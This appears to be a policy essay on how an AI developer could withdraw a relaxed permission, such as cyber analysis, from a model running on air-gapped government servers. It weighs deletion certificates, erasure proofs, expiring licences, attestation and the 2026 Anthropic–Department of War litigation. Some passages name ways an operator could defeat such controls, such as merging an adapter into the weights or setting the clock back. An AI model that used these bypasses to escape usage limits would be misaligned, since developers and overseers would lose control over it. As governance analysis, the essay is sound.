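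The certificate is useful even though it doesn't prove that the official's statement is true. To sign it honestly, an official has to find out where the copies are, which may reveal a forgotten test server. The official also takes personal responsibility for the statement. If a copy turns up later, the developer can show that the agency had no right to keep it and may have misrepresented the facts.

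A thorough search for copies of the model has to include the servers that run it, any second site that takes over during a failure, backups, test environments and the drive used to bring the weights in. Administrators can search for a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, but this finds only exact copies. If an engineer compressed the weights to save memory, or the agency fine-tuned them, the new file has a different hash even though the model behaves much like the original.

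Computer scientists have designed a test called a proof of secure erasure, which can show that one particular device no longer holds the data. Suppose the device can store S bytes. The tester fills it with S bytes of random data and then sends a short key. The device has to return a fingerprint calculated from the key and all of the data. If it had secretly kept k bytes of the old weights, it would have had room for only S − k bytes of the random data and would have to guess the rest. The chance of guessing correctly is

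1 / 256^k

For k = 16, this is about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. A correct reply therefore shows that the old weights are gone, if the device has no hidden storage and gets no help from another machine. However, the test can't detect a copy of the weights on a second drive in the next room. The developer would also need the agency's permission to run the test on classified equipment.

Encryption offers a more practical method. If every stored copy is encrypted and the only key is in a tamper-resistant hardware module, the operator can make all the copies unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. The developer then has to worry about copies of one small key instead of copies of a very large file. This works only if nobody has saved the weights in readable form. An ordinary server holds decrypted weights in memory while the model runs, and an administrator with full control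 could save them from there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, so with a system like Google's, destroying the key would be more convincing evidence that no readable copy remains.

The Department of War faces a similar problem with its own contractors, who must stop using Claude in their work for the department. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors should expect requests for certifications, reviews of their supply chains and orders to remove products. They must also check for indirect uses, such as a purchased tool that includes Claude. The department can threaten to stop doing business with a contractor whose certification turns out to be false. A developer has much less power over an agency and can't inspect a classified site uninvited.

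### Withdrawing cyber analysis behind an air gap

In the test case, the developer has the right to withdraw permission for cyber analysis, and the agency runs the variant on its own air-gapped servers at two sites, with a backup at a third.

The developer can withdraw the permission by letter the same day, but it needs the agency's help to change what the model answers. The quickest change it can request is for the agency's administrators to remove the cyber analysts' access and place a filter in front of the variant. If the agency agreed, its staff could block the accounts within an hour. They could also tune the filter on real classified reports, which the developer would never see, so it might be more selective than any filter the developer could build without them.

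The agency may well decline or delay the request, and it can just as easily refuse a retrained variant. If it accepts one, it has to delete the old variant from both working sites and the backup. If it forgets the backup, the relaxed variant could accidentally return after the next equipment failure.

The developer could ask for three things: a signed certificate listing each location where the model is installed, permission for a cleared engineer to put test questions to the model at both sites, and a monthly count of prompts that the monitor scored as cyber analysis. The test questions would show which version was answering on the day of the visit. The monthly count would cover the rest of the time, but the agency would produce it, and it would include only the installations the agency had listed.

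If the agency refuses all of this, the developer can stop supplying new versions and pursue a claim under the contract. To win, it would have to show that analysts were still using the model for cyber analysis, but all the records of that use are on the agency's side of the air gap.

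## Permissions built to expire

A developer that cannot access a model once it is installed can arrange, before delivery, for a relaxed permission to expire on a fixed date. The developer then revokes the permission by not renewing it. The parties can write the date into the contract, a file that the software checks, or the rules for decrypting the weights.

### An end date in the contract

A contract can set an end date for one permission and leave the rest of the agreement in force. It might allow cyber analysis until 31 March, require both parties to sign any renewal, and let translation and planning continue for the full term. Nobody has to modify the contract when the date arrives, so the agency can't block the expiry by withholding its signature. GSA's ban on revoking rights probably wouldn't apply, because the agency never had the right beyond that date.

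Other clauses can undo the end date. An agency with an option to extend the whole contract could extend the permission too, unless the option excludes it. An "any lawful use" clause would allow cyber analysis again on 1 April.

On hosted services, developers already have the tools to enforce expiry dates. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to control AI models while they run, counts four vendors that sell access control for individual organisations, projects or keys, including documented procedures for revoking access. A developer that hosts the model can store the end date with the customer's account, and the server will enforce it. On an air-gapped system, something in the installed software also has to expire.

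### A relaxation in a removable part

If only the relaxation should expire, the developer has to keep it separate from the rest of the model. It could deliver a strict model with an adapter, a small removable set of weights that stops it from refusing cyber analysis. The software would load the adapter only while the permission is valid. After the permission expires, the strict model would continue to translate and summarise.

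If the developer can't separate the relaxation, it can deliver two complete models, and the software can switch to the strict one on the expiry date. This takes about twice the storage. In either case, the agency can test the strict model before it signs and see what it would lose.

Companies routinely load and unload adapters to customise models. Using one to give a government agency permissions that expire would be new. An engineer at the agency could defeat a simple version by merging the adapter into the main weights and saving the result.

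*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar choice for chips. A chip could require a licence for any use, which would make the licence a remote off-switch, or only for particular high-risk actions, such as very large training runs. A chip can detect those runs by counting calculations, but it can't distinguish a question about malware from a request for a translation. Limiting a single permission requires that distinction, so the software that runs the model has to make it.

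### A licence file that lapses offline

An offline licence is a short file that states which installation it covers, what it permits and when it ends. The developer signs it with a private key. The installed software has the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If an administrator changes the date in the file, the signature no longer matches and the software rejects the file. To renew the permission, the developer sends a new file, which the agency's staff can carry in on a disc with their security updates.

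Makers of conventional software have long sold licences that expire. But an administrator with full control of the computer can set the clock back or edit the program to skip the expiry check.

Several researchers have proposed moving the check into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains a new licence. Limiting computation instead of time removes the need for a trustworthy clock, but an agency would use up its allowance fastest in a crisis, when it most needs the model.

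*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue such licences, on physical media where necessary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining them with inspections at sites that are often offline. Both proposals are meant to give public authorities control over computing power. A developer withdrawing one permission from one customer would use the same mechanism for a much narrower purpose.

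*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building these controls into a chip as thousands of small security blocks spread across it, so that nobody could disable the authorisation check by attacking one spot. The paper expects the design to take years and the replacement of older chips to take longer. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data per authorisation, which an air-gapped site might forbid because the data could carry secrets. The paper suggests that later versions could license specific model weights, which would let a developer license a relaxed variant separately from the strict model.

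### A key released only to verified hardware

Confidential computing, the technique that guards Gemini's weights on customers' premises, can also protect the expiry check, using hardware that is already on sale. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which program is running before trusting it with a secret. For a relaxed model, the two would work together as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the relaxed weights and delivers them without the key.
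2. The agency's server starts a protected area, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that administrators never receive.
3. The processor calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the software in that area. It signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A key service checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches software the developer has approved.
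5. If both are correct, the service sends the decryption key into the protected area, where the software can decrypt the weights and run the model.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that performs these checks on both the main processor and the graphics processors that run the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown from this protection of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

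Withholding the key only stops the model from restarting. A model already running has the key in memory and could continue for months. The approved software therefore needs its own expiry check, which unloads the relaxed weights when the licence ends. Attestation protects that check, because an administrator who removed it would change the software's hash, and the key service would then withhold the key.

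On an air-gapped system, the key service has to be on the agency's premises, so it needs protection too. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research design, runs this service in its own protected area and gives applications their secrets only after successful attestation. Its users can set the conditions for releasing a secret, and an expiry date could be one of them. The system would still need to guard against someone setting the clock back. The software could record the latest time it has read and reject any earlier time, but an administrator might erase that record by restoring an old copy of the disk.

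Wider use of confidential computing is still a goal, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks it fourth in importance. A developer that wanted an expiring key for a single relaxed permission would have to combine components that others built mainly to prevent theft.

### Choosing the length of a licence

A shorter licence lets the developer revoke a permission sooner but creates more chances for a renewal to go wrong. Suppose the permission keeps working for 14 days after the licence ends, so that a late renewal does no harm. If the developer decides to revoke at a random moment during a licence of L days, the permission lasts another L/2 + 14 days on average and L + 14 days at most.

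Suppose also that each renewal has a 1% chance of arriving after the 14-day grace period, perhaps because a courier was delayed or an official was on leave. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one unintended lockout in a year with n renewals is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Licence length | Average wait | Longest wait | Renewals a year | Yearly chance of an unintended lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
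| 30 days | 29 days | 44 days | 12 | About 11% |
| 90 days | 59 days | 104 days | 4 | About 4% |
| 180 days | 104 days | 194 days | 2 | About 2% |

These waits assume that the developer issues each licence on the day the old one ends. If it sends each licence 10 days early to allow for delivery, every wait in the table grows by 10 days, because the developer can't recall a licence that the agency already has. A longer grace period also lengthens the waits, but it makes lockouts less likely.

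### Outages, stolen keys and physical access

A military customer's main worry is that a licence could lapse during an operation. In a March 2026 podcast, Emil Michael of the Department of War imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He wanted a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle", according to WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026).

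An expiring licence is at least predictable, since the agency knows the date months ahead. It also works without a connection to the developer. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) requires this in its design, in which a slow process issues licences, a fast local process enforces them, and nothing at the moment of use may depend on reaching the issuer. A failed network link would therefore have no immediate effect.

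If only the relaxation lapses, most of the agency's work continues, but a cyber analyst could still lose the permission in the middle of an attack. The developer could give the agency a sealed 30-day emergency licence, which the agency could open on its own authority as long as it reported doing so afterwards. With an ordinary licence of 90 days, the emergency licence would raise the longest wait from 104 to 134 days.

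Another objection is that licences give attackers a new target. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names forged licences as a key risk, and anyone who stole the developer's signing key could renew a relaxation indefinitely. But the thief couldn't end a valid licence early if the software has no command for cancelling one. An attacker would have to block renewals until the grace period ran out to cause an outage, which gives the agency time to notice.

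A licence could require signatures from two of three key holders: the developer, the agency and an outside body. A thief would then need two keys to forge a licence, and losing one key would not prevent renewal. But the agency and the outside body could renew the permission against the developer's wishes. A developer that wants to keep the power to revoke has to make its own signature compulsory and keep a well-protected spare key in case it loses the first.

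The customer also has physical possession of the machines. Confidential computing is designed to resist attacks by other software, including the operating system, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that it isn't designed to withstand a physical attacker. An intelligence agency may employ people who can extract a key from a chip, so no licence can reliably stop a government determined to keep a permission.

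An expiring licence is more useful against neglect. A forgotten backup of the relaxed weights would stop working without anyone having to find it. To keep using the permission, someone at the agency would have to break the protection deliberately, probably with help from colleagues and in violation of the contract. Many officials would hesitate to do that, even if they would leave an old model running.

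### Whether a military buyer would accept an expiry date

The Department of War would probably refuse permissions built to expire. At a February 2026 meeting with Anthropic, Secretary Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The appeals court's September ruling gives the department another reason to resist expiry dates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations, and did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part. The National Law Review describes the decision as focusing on a supplier's potential to deny or limit functions the government considers necessary. An expiry date limits a function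 by design, so the department might have a stronger case against a developer that insisted on one than it had against Anthropic.

The developer could reply that the statute is aimed at someone who might "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a system. A department that has examined an expiry date, tested it and agreed to it in writing would struggle to call it unwanted. The law may also change. The court split two to one, and Anthropic has challenged the decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

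Renewals could raise suspicion too. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July hearing at which the government's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that every new model is another opportunity to slip in a hidden restriction. With monthly licences, the department would receive twelve more files a year from a company it distrusts. But a licence file can be a few readable lines and a signature, so staff can inspect all of it, which they can't do with a model's billions of weights.

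A developer might persuade a reluctant buyer to accept an expiring permission by offering something extra in return, such as a more capable cyber model. Civilian agencies may be easier to persuade because their work is less likely to involve a sudden emergency.

### Exceptions granted case by case

A developer can also keep a restriction in place by default and lift it for one operation at a time. Each exception ends with the operation, so the developer has no long-running permission to revoke. But the agency has to ask every time, and the developer needs staff with security clearances who can hear the details and answer quickly.

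Anthropic and the Department of War disagree about whether the company proposed such an arrangement. In early December 2025, Michael asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official summarised the answer to the Washington Post as "You could call us and we'd work it out", according to Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike*.

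Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael repeated his account in a March 2026 court declaration. He had described the proposal in his earlier memorandum as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict that chain beyond its usage policies. It noted that Michael's phrase referred to Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions. Mongan and colleagues say the company never asked for an approval role and that it proposed contract language disavowing any operational veto.

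This suggests how the accounts could have come to differ, though it does not settle what Amodei said in December. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by offering to consider exceptions, while Michael heard that he would need a company's permission during an attack. The written proposals are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than either side's memory of a tense conversation. If they allowed missile defence in advance, as the company says, officials would not have needed to call Anthropic before intercepting a missile.

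Phoning the developer for approval is unworkable when the military has 90 seconds to act. Emergencies need a standing exception, which the parties can agree on beforehand and review on a fixed date. Individual approval is more practical for work that takes weeks to plan, such as a cyber operation against a known network. The developer could also issue a few single-use licences in advance. The agency could use one without calling and report it later, but would have to ask for more once it had used them all.

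### Cyber analysis on a 90-day licence

Suppose the agency in the test case has the same two air-gapped sites and backup as before, but the developer put the relaxed cyber permission in an encrypted adapter before delivery. The contract sets an end date for the permission, followed by a 14-day grace period. Each renewal extends the end date by 90 days.

The developer decides to withdraw the permission on day 182, two days after the second renewal. The current licence runs until day 270 and the grace period until day 284, so analysts keep the permission for another 102 days. If the developer had decided five days earlier, the analysts would have lost it after 17 days. With 30-day licences, a decision on day 182 would take effect after 42 days.

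The developer doesn't need the agency's consent, because it only has to withhold the next licence. On day 284, the software at both sites unloads the adapter, and the strict model continues with translation and planning. If the agency later starts the backup, the same check prevents the adapter from loading there. The developer would still have to ask for a visit to find out whether anyone has bypassed the check.

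If the developer delivered the variant without an expiry date, it can't withdraw the permission by letting it expire. The developer would have to ask the agency to replace a model that works indefinitely with one that could lose a permission in three months, and the agency would have little reason to agree.

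## Whether the developer should hold the power to revoke

A developer has a good case for being able to revoke a relaxation if it gives the agency notice and time to adjust. The case is much weaker if revocation would make the model stop doing a task in the middle of an operation. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about sudden withdrawal, although Anthropic denied wanting that power.

Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over two limits that had been in Anthropic's terms from the start, so their dispute was not strictly about revocation. Both sides' arguments still apply to revocation, but the government's objections are stronger in that case because the agency's staff have come to rely on the permission by the time it is revoked.

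### What the developer knows

Anthropic's main argument was that it understood its own models. In an email of 15 January 2026, Dario Amodei told Emil Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Applied to revocation, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

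1. The developer understands how its model fails better than any customer does.
2. Some failures and misuses come to light only after delivery.
3. The developer's other remedies are too slow to prevent serious harm.
4. The developer should therefore be able to withdraw a permission itself.

The developer trains the model, tests it at length and hears about failures from customers everywhere. Anthropic drew on this knowledge when it said it believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and the department runs its own tests on realistic tasks. Neither can judge alone whether Claude is fit for a particular military task, because the developer knows more about the model and the department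 knows more about the work.

Some problems appear only after delivery, even though the model itself doesn't change. A researcher may find a new way around its remaining refusals, or a journalist may learn what the customer is doing with it. Microsoft, for example, learned from a newspaper how an Israeli military unit was using its cloud. But if outsiders often make these discoveries, the developer's special knowledge is a weaker reason for letting the developer decide whether to revoke permissions.

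The developer is mostly right that its contractual remedies are slow, since standard government terms require a contractor with a complaint to file a claim and keep working. But officials can act much faster than a court. If a developer warned the department that its model sometimes mistook ambulances for military vehicles, a commander could stop using it for targeting the same day. The developer needs its own power to revoke permissions only if officials would ignore a well-founded warning. They might ignore one because they have no substitute for the model, or because they disagree that the use is wrong.

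Amodei also made a moral argument that doesn't depend on technical knowledge. In his statement of 26 February, he warned that a few uses of AI could harm democratic values instead of protecting them, and wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. In an essay the month before, he had called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The argument is most persuasive for domestic surveillance, because mass surveillance could make it harder for voters to remove a government that abuses its powers. People who oppose company control usually cite voters' ability to do this as the check on such abuse.

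Conscience clearly justifies refusing to sell. Even Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It is less clear that conscience justifies taking back something the agency already uses. A developer could refuse the next contract and help the agency move to another supplier, as Amodei offered to do, but the use the developer objects to would continue in the meantime.

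A right to revoke permissions based on conscience would also belong to every developer, including those whose values Anthropic's supporters dislike. One company might withdraw a permission to prevent mass surveillance, and another might do so to stop an agency from sharing intelligence with an ally that the company's owner opposes.

### Who decides what the military does

Hegseth argued from democratic authority. In his post of 27 February, he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The commander-in-chief and the American people, he wrote, would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Together with Michael's concerns, this gives an argument against revocation:

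1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military acts within the law.
2. A supplier that can withdraw a capability can block those decisions.
3. Withdrawal during an operation could cost lives.
4. A company could threaten withdrawal to get its way in a commercial dispute.
5. No developer should therefore hold the power.

Amodei accepted the first premise in his February statement, acknowledging that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The difficulty is the word "lawful", because the department's own lawyers usually decide first whether a use is lawful, and a secret use may never reach a court.

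Whether withdrawal blocks a military decision depends on timing. A truck maker does not take command of a convoy by declining to sell armoured trucks, but it comes much closer if it can stop its trucks on the road. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A developer would find it harder to say this about a revocation after delivery, because a particular event usually prompts it. Officials would suspect that the developer was reacting to a mission it disliked.

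Revoking permissions can endanger lives when the developer hosts the model, because it could change a filter within minutes. Claude Gov did not present that danger, because Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Advance notice reduces the risk but doesn't always remove it, since there may be no good time to withdraw a tool from an army in combat. The department needed about seven months to replace Claude, even though it wanted to, and it was at war with Iran for part of that time.

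Leaving a relaxation in place can also lead to deaths, because a model that refuses less may help choose the wrong target. The risk to lives from either revoking or keeping it depends on what the model does and how well people check its work.

A company could use the power to revoke permissions as commercial leverage. In February 2026, Claude was the only leading chatbot on classified networks, so a threat to withdraw it would have been serious. The power would also pass to any new leaders or owners of the company. Anthropic itself does not appear to have been bargaining for money. It estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue and between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients.

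Hegseth's threats to exclude the company or compel it to supply the model showed that the government had leverage too. The power to revoke might give developers some protection against such threats, but it would also give both sides another way to escalate a dispute.

### The Michael memorandum

The department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the talks, from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat to national security. He gave four reasons:

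- Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the department more than the law does.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that their contract allowed.

Anthropic placed in the court record press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

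Michael's four reasons concern whether the department could trust its supplier. None of them shows that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and the District Court found nothing in the administrative record to explain how it could. Trust matters more when the supplier has control. If Anthropic had been able to tighten a filter on Claude Gov remotely, its questions about an operation could reasonably have worried a commander.

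The memorandum is also hard to reconcile with Michael's conduct. On the morning of 4 March, two days after he signed it, he emailed Amodei a draft agreement with the comment "I think we are very close here". An official who believed Anthropic might sabotage operations would have had little reason to hurry towards a new contract, even though a department can negotiate with a supplier it distrusts.

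### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the department by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The table draws on Lin's order and, for the appeals court's decision, on an account by RedState and a summary for government contractors carried by Mondaq (2026).

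| Question | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute applied? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the statute require malice? | Yes, it targets covert or hostile acts | No |
| Can a supplier's open restrictions qualify? | No | Yes, including refusals trained into a model |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected the "all lawful purposes" term |
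| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated the Fifth Amendment | No, it was a harmless error |
| Did the department justify rejecting milder measures? | No | Yes |

Much of the difference comes from how the statutes are worded. Congress passed what is now § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into the military's classified networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that an open disagreement about contract terms is nothing like this. She noted that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She found that the department had singled out Anthropic for asking questions and explaining its position in public.

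Section 4713 covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. He called this a "certainty" and not just a risk, since the company says openly that it does so. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that they made no legal difference. Anthropic's lack of access after deployment did not help its case either, because training happens before delivery.

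Henderson thought this reading of "manipulate" was much too broad. RedState, which otherwise sympathised with the government, reported that she read the word in context and concluded that Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, not a company openly enforcing known restrictions on its own product. Her interpretation would protect a developer that told the agency before delivery how and when it might revoke a permission, while under the majority's interpretation that disclosure could help the government prove its case.

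The judges in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to their order as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

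The two courts also disagreed about why the department acted, and the statutes don't explain that difference. Lin relied heavily on timing. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years, and during that time had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until after the talks had become public. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin concluded that accepting the department's terms would not have protected the company.

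The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but found that the company's refusal of the clause had led to its exclusion. There is evidence for both the advocacy and the refusal as causes. The dispute would not have arisen without the refusal, but the refusal alone doesn't explain why Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts or tried to punish it far beyond the military. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

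It also remains unclear whether Claude Gov would refuse to help with mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The majority treated Claude's trained refusals as a threat to operations, while Lin found it undisputed that the department's usage policy was only a contractual limit. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic trains its models in general safety as well as setting contract terms, but they don't settle the question. The department had the model and could have tested it with thousands of such requests. Lin called the memorandum the government's entire rationale, and her description of it mentions no such test.

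### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. If the court agrees, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while all its active judges consider the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and courts of appeals grant very few such petitions.

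The California ruling may also face further review. The government appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now both decisions stand, so the department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts under § 4713, but a permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures that Lin struck down.

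### The cost of having no access

Anthropic answered Michael's fear of a shutdown during combat with its best factual defence, that it had no way to disable or alter a deployed model. Without that access, Anthropic also cannot restore a restriction it relaxed in Claude Gov, even if it learns that an agency is misusing the permission.

A developer can't consistently assure a military customer that it has no control after delivery and assure the public that it can stop misuse. It has to choose one assurance, or offer limited control and describe it accurately to both audiences. OpenAI has emphasised control, saying that it runs its own safety stack for the department. If that is accurate, OpenAI is better able than Anthropic to restore a refusal, but also more exposed to the fear that Michael described.

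The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this choice harder, because having no control after delivery did not protect Anthropic. Mondaq advises contractors that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. A developer that restored a refusal by retraining would fit that description closely. In the test case, the agency might not need to argue about the contract, because Section 4713 gives the heads of civilian agencies similar powers, so any agency could try to exclude the developer as a supply chain risk.

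Developers that want government business may train fewer refusals into their government variants and give up any means of adding more later. A military customer would gain reliability, but only the customer could correct a relaxation that turned out to be a mistake.

The ruling allows the department to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it to. OpenAI has published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without receiving a similar designation. The department appears to tolerate restrictions that it has agreed to, so a right to revoke that both sides sign is safer for a developer than one it claims afterwards.

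### Judging whether to withdraw

Even a well-meaning developer could do more harm than good by revoking a permission on weak evidence. Suppose it suspects misuse, and the probability that it is right is q. If it is right, withdrawing the permission prevents harm of size H. Whether or not it is right, the agency loses legitimate work worth C. The expected benefit exceeds the cost only if

qH > C, or q > C/H

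If the misuse would do four times as much harm as withdrawing the permissions, the developer should withdraw them once it is more than 25% sure that the misuse is happening. During an operation in which soldiers depend on the model, withdrawal might do as much harm as the misuse, and then even certainty would not justify it. Giving notice reduces the harm of withdrawal because the agency can prepare, but it also lets the suspected misuse continue for longer.

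A developer cut off from its model by an air gap can't easily estimate these quantities, because it sees neither the prompts nor the operations. The agency can see both, but it has an interest in finding that nothing is wrong. This is a reason to involve someone with the necessary clearance and no stake in the contract, such as the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the secretary. But an inspector general's investigation can take months, so it wouldn't satisfy a developer whose main complaint is that other remedies are slow.

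### Limits set by Congress

Some of the disagreement would disappear if Congress decided which uses to forbid. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth would then set the limits alone, and the same rule would apply to every supplier, so the department could not avoid it by switching to a more compliant company.

Anthropic's own argument about surveillance supports legislation. It told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy some records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read millions of such records, but a language model could help combine them into a profile of each person. If the problem is a gap in the law, closing it is a more complete remedy than one company's usage policy.

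A new statute would also work well with an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause would stop permitting any use that Congress banned, without a contract modification or action by the developer. The ban would apply to both hosted and air-gapped models. An installed model would still answer as before, but officials who used it for the banned purpose would be breaking the law, and investigators with security clearances could examine the logs that the developer can't see.

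Congress has legislated only narrowly on related subjects. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, it declared a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. The defence department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it by itself.

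The defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 is an obvious place for broader limits, because Congress passes such an act every year and this is the first since the dispute became public. The act would settle the argument between Anthropic and the department only if it defined mass surveillance and autonomous weapons precisely enough for an official to apply the definitions. Congress could also amend § 4713 to specify whether openly disclosed restrictions count as manipulation, which would resolve the disagreement between Katsas and Henderson whatever the full court decides.

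When Google accepted the "any lawful use" terms, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI. If Congress did pass a limit, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Statutes are also too general and too slow to deal with a newly discovered fault in one model. Congress could ban the use of AI to select human targets without approval, for example, but it could hardly decide whether a particular version of Claude was safe for cyber analysis.

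Oversight also depends on the executive's cooperation. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. An analysis in Just Security had urged congressional overseers to take possible abuse of this authority seriously. A law limiting how the military uses AI would need stronger reporting rules than these, or a way for outsiders to enforce it.

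### Evidence that could change the argument

Anthropic objects to lethal autonomous warfare partly on grounds of reliability, so testing could weaken its case. If an independent body with access to realistic military data found that a newer model made fewer targeting errors than trained people, the company would lose its main technical reason for the limit. If the tests instead exposed failures that the department's own evaluations had missed, the department would find it harder to argue that it doesn't need the developer's judgement.

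One documented case of a supplier cutting off a capability during an operation, or threatening to do so over price, would greatly strengthen the government's position. The record against Anthropic contains no such case. The position would be weaker if an agency received a clear warning about a dangerous failure, kept using the model and caused the harm the developer had predicted.

Domestic surveillance is harder to settle with evidence. Amodei objected to Claude's reliability there too, but he also thought some surveillance would be wrong even if the model worked perfectly. A more accurate model could strengthen the second objection, because the government could watch more people with fewer mistakes.
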